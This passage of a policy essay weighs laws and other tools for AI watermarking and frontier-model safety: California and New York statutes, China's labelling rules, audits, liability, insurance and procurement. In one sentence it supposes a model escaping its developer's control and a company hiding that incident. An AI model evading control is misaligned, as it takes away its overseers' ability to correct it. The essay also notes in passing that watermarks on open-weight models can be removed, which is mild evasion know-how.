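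As far as technically feasible, providers must put a hidden record in each file with the provider's name, the system and version, the time, and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free tool that checks for the record. Outsiders can easily test compliance by generating a picture and uploading it to the tool. They can't run a similar test on OpenAI's and Anthropic's text detectors, because access to those is restricted.

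The Act requires the record to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which is more realistic for images and video than for audio. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* reports a small test of three watermarks from Meta. The image and video detectors found the mark in all 10 original files and in 19 of 20 copies that the researchers compressed, sped up or made noisy. The audio detector found it in all 5 originals but in only 1 of 10 altered copies.

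The Act's main weakness is its penalty. When the Act took effect, the penalty was $5,000 a day for each violation, so one continuing violation would cost a provider about $1.8 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would save money by breaking the law if marking its pictures would reduce that revenue by 0.02%. A court might find several violations, which would increase the total. Only public authorities can sue, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes, so enforcement also depends on whether they have the time and staff to bring a case.

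Since September 2025, China has required providers to put visible labels on AI-generated content, including text, and hidden labels in the metadata of files. A user can ask for content without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. The rules apply to DeepSeek, Alibaba and their domestic rivals, so a company that obeys them shouldn't lose customers to a Chinese competitor with no legal duty to do the same.

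Providers lose few customers because of the rules, partly because the labels on text are easy to delete. There is also little evidence of how well companies comply, since the Future of Life Institute's ratings reflected what the national standard required. *Watermarking Without Standards* describes enforcement as uneven even under directive systems such as China's earlier rules on synthetic media. A researcher could learn more by requesting 1,000 texts from each chatbot and counting how many have a label.

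### Linking standards, audits and penalties

California and the EU both want watermarks to survive ordinary changes, but neither law specifies how much change. Legislators often leave such numbers to later rules, as Congress did in the US Clean Air Act, which directs the Environmental Protection Agency to set the limits on pollutants. Nobody has yet set the numbers for watermarks, so a company can add a weak watermark and still claim to comply.

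*Watermarking Without Standards* proposes closing this gap with shared tests, independent audits and penalties. Every provider would submit its watermark to the same tests and publish the results. Accredited auditors would check any system used in a sensitive setting, such as an election or a school. A company that failed or refused an audit could be fined, named on a public list, or barred from selling in regulated sectors.

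A draft scorecard gives full marks to a detector that finds at least 95% of marked content at a false positive rate of 1%. OpenAI's textGrain would reach this level on 400-token psychology passages but not on 200-token ones. To get full marks for robustness, detection must fall by less than 5% when someone swaps words for synonyms. Heavier editing reduces textGrain's detection by far more than 5%, so a regulator would have to start with a much lower pass mark for edited text.

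Auditors could test the company's detector without the secret key, by submitting passages and recording its answers. Their queries would be limited so that nobody could use the audit to learn how to remove the mark. Audits would happen before release, at regular intervals afterwards, and after any serious failure. The tests would also have to vary so that companies couldn't tailor their systems to them. Volkswagen's diesel engines passed the standard laboratory test for years before independent researchers measured their emissions on the road.

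The proposal handles checking well, but its strictest requirements apply only to sensitive settings. A school could insist on an audited chatbot in its classrooms while its students used a different one at home. To protect teachers, the proposal would need to set a minimum score on the basic tests for every general-purpose chatbot, not just require that the results be published.

California has started to regulate AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. One sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that verify AI systems. The other requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered people can carry out the audits that law covers. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) says that Connecticut and Virginia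 already had similar laws. A registry can keep out unqualified auditors, but the state still needs a standard for registered auditors to apply.

### Disclosure laws for the largest developers

Other state laws concern frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine a company that doesn't follow its own. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

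The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, register with the state, and submit an assessment of catastrophic risks every three months (WRFA-LP, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, 2026). They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write more detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

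Some serious competitors may escape the RAISE Act. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that the strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A computing threshold becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If a model needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year and better methods cut that by two thirds, a developer could build an equally capable model next year with about 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations and fall outside the law.

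The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's revenue was more than $3 million an hour. A fine that size may be enough to make a company publish a document, which costs little. But it is a weak deterrent if the company might lose a $50 million contract by admitting that a model had escaped its control.

New York keeps incident reports out of its public records, which gives companies less reason to hide incidents but also prevents customers from learning which companies had them. The state will publish a yearly summary, and the public can report suspected incidents.

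Both laws leave companies a lot of freedom to choose their safeguards, so a careless company can comply with a weaker framework than a careful one. SB 53 even gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state can punish them for breaking their own promises. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the California bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied. The law still helps outsiders compare companies, but it does little to protect a company whose safeguards are more expensive than its rivals'.

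### Would a federal law help?

Members of Congress have proposed replacing state AI laws with national rules. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A September Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

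The Senate approach could impose much stronger penalties than New York's RAISE Act. If a model would earn $20 million a week, blocking it for ten weeks would cost its developer over 60 times the RAISE Act's maximum fine for a repeat violation. A national law would also spare companies from following different rules in every state. But a federal law that cancels state duties without adding any of its own would leave careful companies with less protection than before.

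The Trump administration has its own framework for releasing frontier models, which *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes as a de facto licensing system. In mid-October the government still hadn't published the framework, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. A company can't tell whether a secret rule binds its rivals, so it can't rely on the rule when deciding how careful it can be without losing out to them.

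The companies' positions are mixed. WilmerHale reports that leading AI executives met President Trump in September to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation. That month, OpenAI also supported California's two auditing laws and called for "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. A company's support for binding rules means more if the rules would require something it doesn't already do.

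### Liability and insurance

A liability law makes a company pay for the harm it causes and lets it choose its own safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 5% to 1%. It prevents an average of $20 million of harm a year, so society is better off if the company installs it. Whether the company is better off depends on how much of the harm it would have to pay for.

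| Situation | Average yearly saving to the company | Worth $10 million? |
|---|---|---|
| The company always pays in full | $20 million | Yes |
| Victims win compensation only 30% of the time | $6 million | No |
| The company has only $200 million to pay with | $8 million | No |
| It is fully insured, and the premium reflects the safeguard | At least $20 million | Yes |
| It is fully insured at the same premium either way | Nothing | No |

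Courts could award higher damages to victims who win their cases, to make up for the cases that victims lose. If 30% succeed, damages would have to be about 3.3 times the harm. But higher damages don't help if the company can't pay them, which is a particular problem for catastrophes.

Under negligence law, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a court could compare the cost of a precaution with the average harm it would prevent. By that test, a company that left out the $10 million safeguard would be negligent. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was careful, so the court doesn't have to know which safeguards the company could have used. This is useful when the company understands its technology much better than any judge.

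Compulsory insurance could ensure that victims are paid even if the company goes bankrupt. It would also give the company a reason to be careful, provided that the insurer could inspect its safeguards and charge less for good ones. But insurers have little experience of AI disasters, and Anthropic has warned investors that insurers might be unable to cover the damage. If no insurer sold the required cover, the law would amount to a ban.

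Liability is a poor way to encourage companies to watermark text. If unmarked essays waste $20 worth of time a year for each of a million teachers, the total harm is $20 million, but no teacher will hire a lawyer over $20. Few could prove which chatbot wrote an essay. A company that marks its text might also face more lawsuits than one that doesn't, because the watermark helps people show that its product was involved.

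Liability works better when the harm is serious and the victim can tell which product caused it. California's SB 1119 lets a child harmed by a violation of its rules on companion chatbots, or the child's parent, sue the operator. The law also requires independent child safety audits, which could help families prove their case. Such a law would have given a company like Character.AI a clearer financial reason to protect children from the start.

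Governments and campaigners can also sue before anyone has proved a large loss. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Three days earlier, a coalition of advocacy groups had sued five leading AI companies to halt further development (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). An order against OpenAI alone could send its customers to less careful rivals. Covering all five companies would reduce that problem, but a judge would have to decide how fast a whole industry may develop.

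### Conditions on public contracts

A government can refuse to buy products that lack a safeguard, even if it has no power to regulate them. The United States already does this with encryption. Accredited private laboratories test encryption software and hardware at the vendor's expense, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) certifies the products that pass, and federal purchasing rules require the certificate. *Watermarking Without Standards* proposes the same arrangement for watermarks because NIST can't regulate companies.

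Compliance with procurement conditions is fairly easy to check, since the buyer can demand test results before it pays. The conditions' effect depends on how much the contract is worth to the company. Suppose a condition requires a company to mark its text, which would cost it $50 million a year, mostly in lost customers. The company would accept the condition if it earned $200 million a year in profit from public contracts, but would give up the contracts if it earned only $20 million from them.

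Schools and public universities might be the best buyers to start with, because they would benefit directly from text watermarks. A university that pays for a chatbot for all its students could require the provider to watermark its text and give the university access to the detector. Students could still use another chatbot, but the contract would bring business to a provider that might lose other customers because of watermarking.

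A government can also use its purchasing power to discourage caution. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began because the department wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use Claude. Procurement helps careful companies only while the buyer wants their safeguards, and a new administration can reverse purchasing requirements more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

### Open models and foreign providers

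A marking rule may push determined users towards models it can't be enforced on. People can remove the watermarking software from an open-weight model, and a foreign company with no office or assets in a country can ignore that country's fines. Both problems get worse as open and foreign models approach the quality of the best American ones.

Laws can still apply to some of these models. The AI Act exempts open-source systems from many duties, but not from Article 50. In California, a provider that learns that a business has altered its licensed system to remove the required marks has 72 hours to end the licence or warn the business. After a warning, the business has 96 hours to fix the problem or stop using the system. The provider doesn't have to look for violations, so this does little about people who alter a model quietly. From 2027, California will also put duties on websites that host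 generative AI models and on large online platforms.

Researchers are also trying to build watermarks into the models themselves. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* describes one method that trains a new model on text from a watermarked one, so that the new model learns to produce the watermark without separate software. Another method makes small, secret changes to the model's weights. These watermarks would stay with a downloaded model and might survive some modification, though someone with enough skill and computing power could probably retrain the model to remove them.

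How much an escape route matters depends on who uses it. A rule that catches careless students is still useful if a few experts avoid it by running their own models, but a rule against weapons assistance is much less useful if even one expert can do so, because a single success could kill thousands of people. Rules about the most dangerous abilities therefore need wider international coverage than rules about marking essays.

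### Costs that small companies can't absorb

A rule meant to protect careful companies could instead protect large ones if it costs every company the same amount. A cost of $2 million a year would be 20% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million, but less than 0.01% for one that earns $30 billion. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws partly because they could add to a patchwork of different standards, which would be hardest on companies with few lawyers.

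Legislators can exempt small companies, as the RAISE Act does for its strictest duties. This makes sense when the danger comes mainly from models that are very expensive to train. It makes less sense for watermarks, because a small company's cheap chatbot can also write an unmarked essay. If only large companies have to watermark their chatbots' text, the law creates the rival without watermarks that OpenAI asked about in its 2023 survey.

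A better marking law would cover everyone and make compliance cheap. SB 1000 lets providers use a third-party tool to check for marks, so a start-up doesn't have to build its own. *Watermarking Without Standards* proposes that the business using a model in a sensitive setting pay for the full audit, rather than the developer that released it for free. Governments could also recognise each other's certificates, as many already do for the security of computer products, so a company would pay for one audit instead of three.

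### Rules that outlast the technology

A mandate can also lock in a technique before anyone knows whether it is the best one. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* notes that researchers have hardly worked out what interoperability, one of the EU's four requirements, means for text watermarks. Companies that have built their systems around today's method may have little reason to develop a better one, especially if regulators already accept it.

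Lawmakers can reduce this risk by specifying a result, such as a minimum detection rate, and leaving the method to the company. They also need to update the requirement, but a company that complied early may then have to pay for compliance twice. California rewrote its Transparency Act less than two months after it took effect, and the new version applied immediately. Morrison Foerster warned companies that they would have to revisit many of their existing measures. A company that had done nothing since August could build for the new rules from the start.

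A transition period would avoid punishing the companies that acted first. For another year, the state could accept systems that met the old standard, but it could require companies that had never complied to meet the new one immediately.
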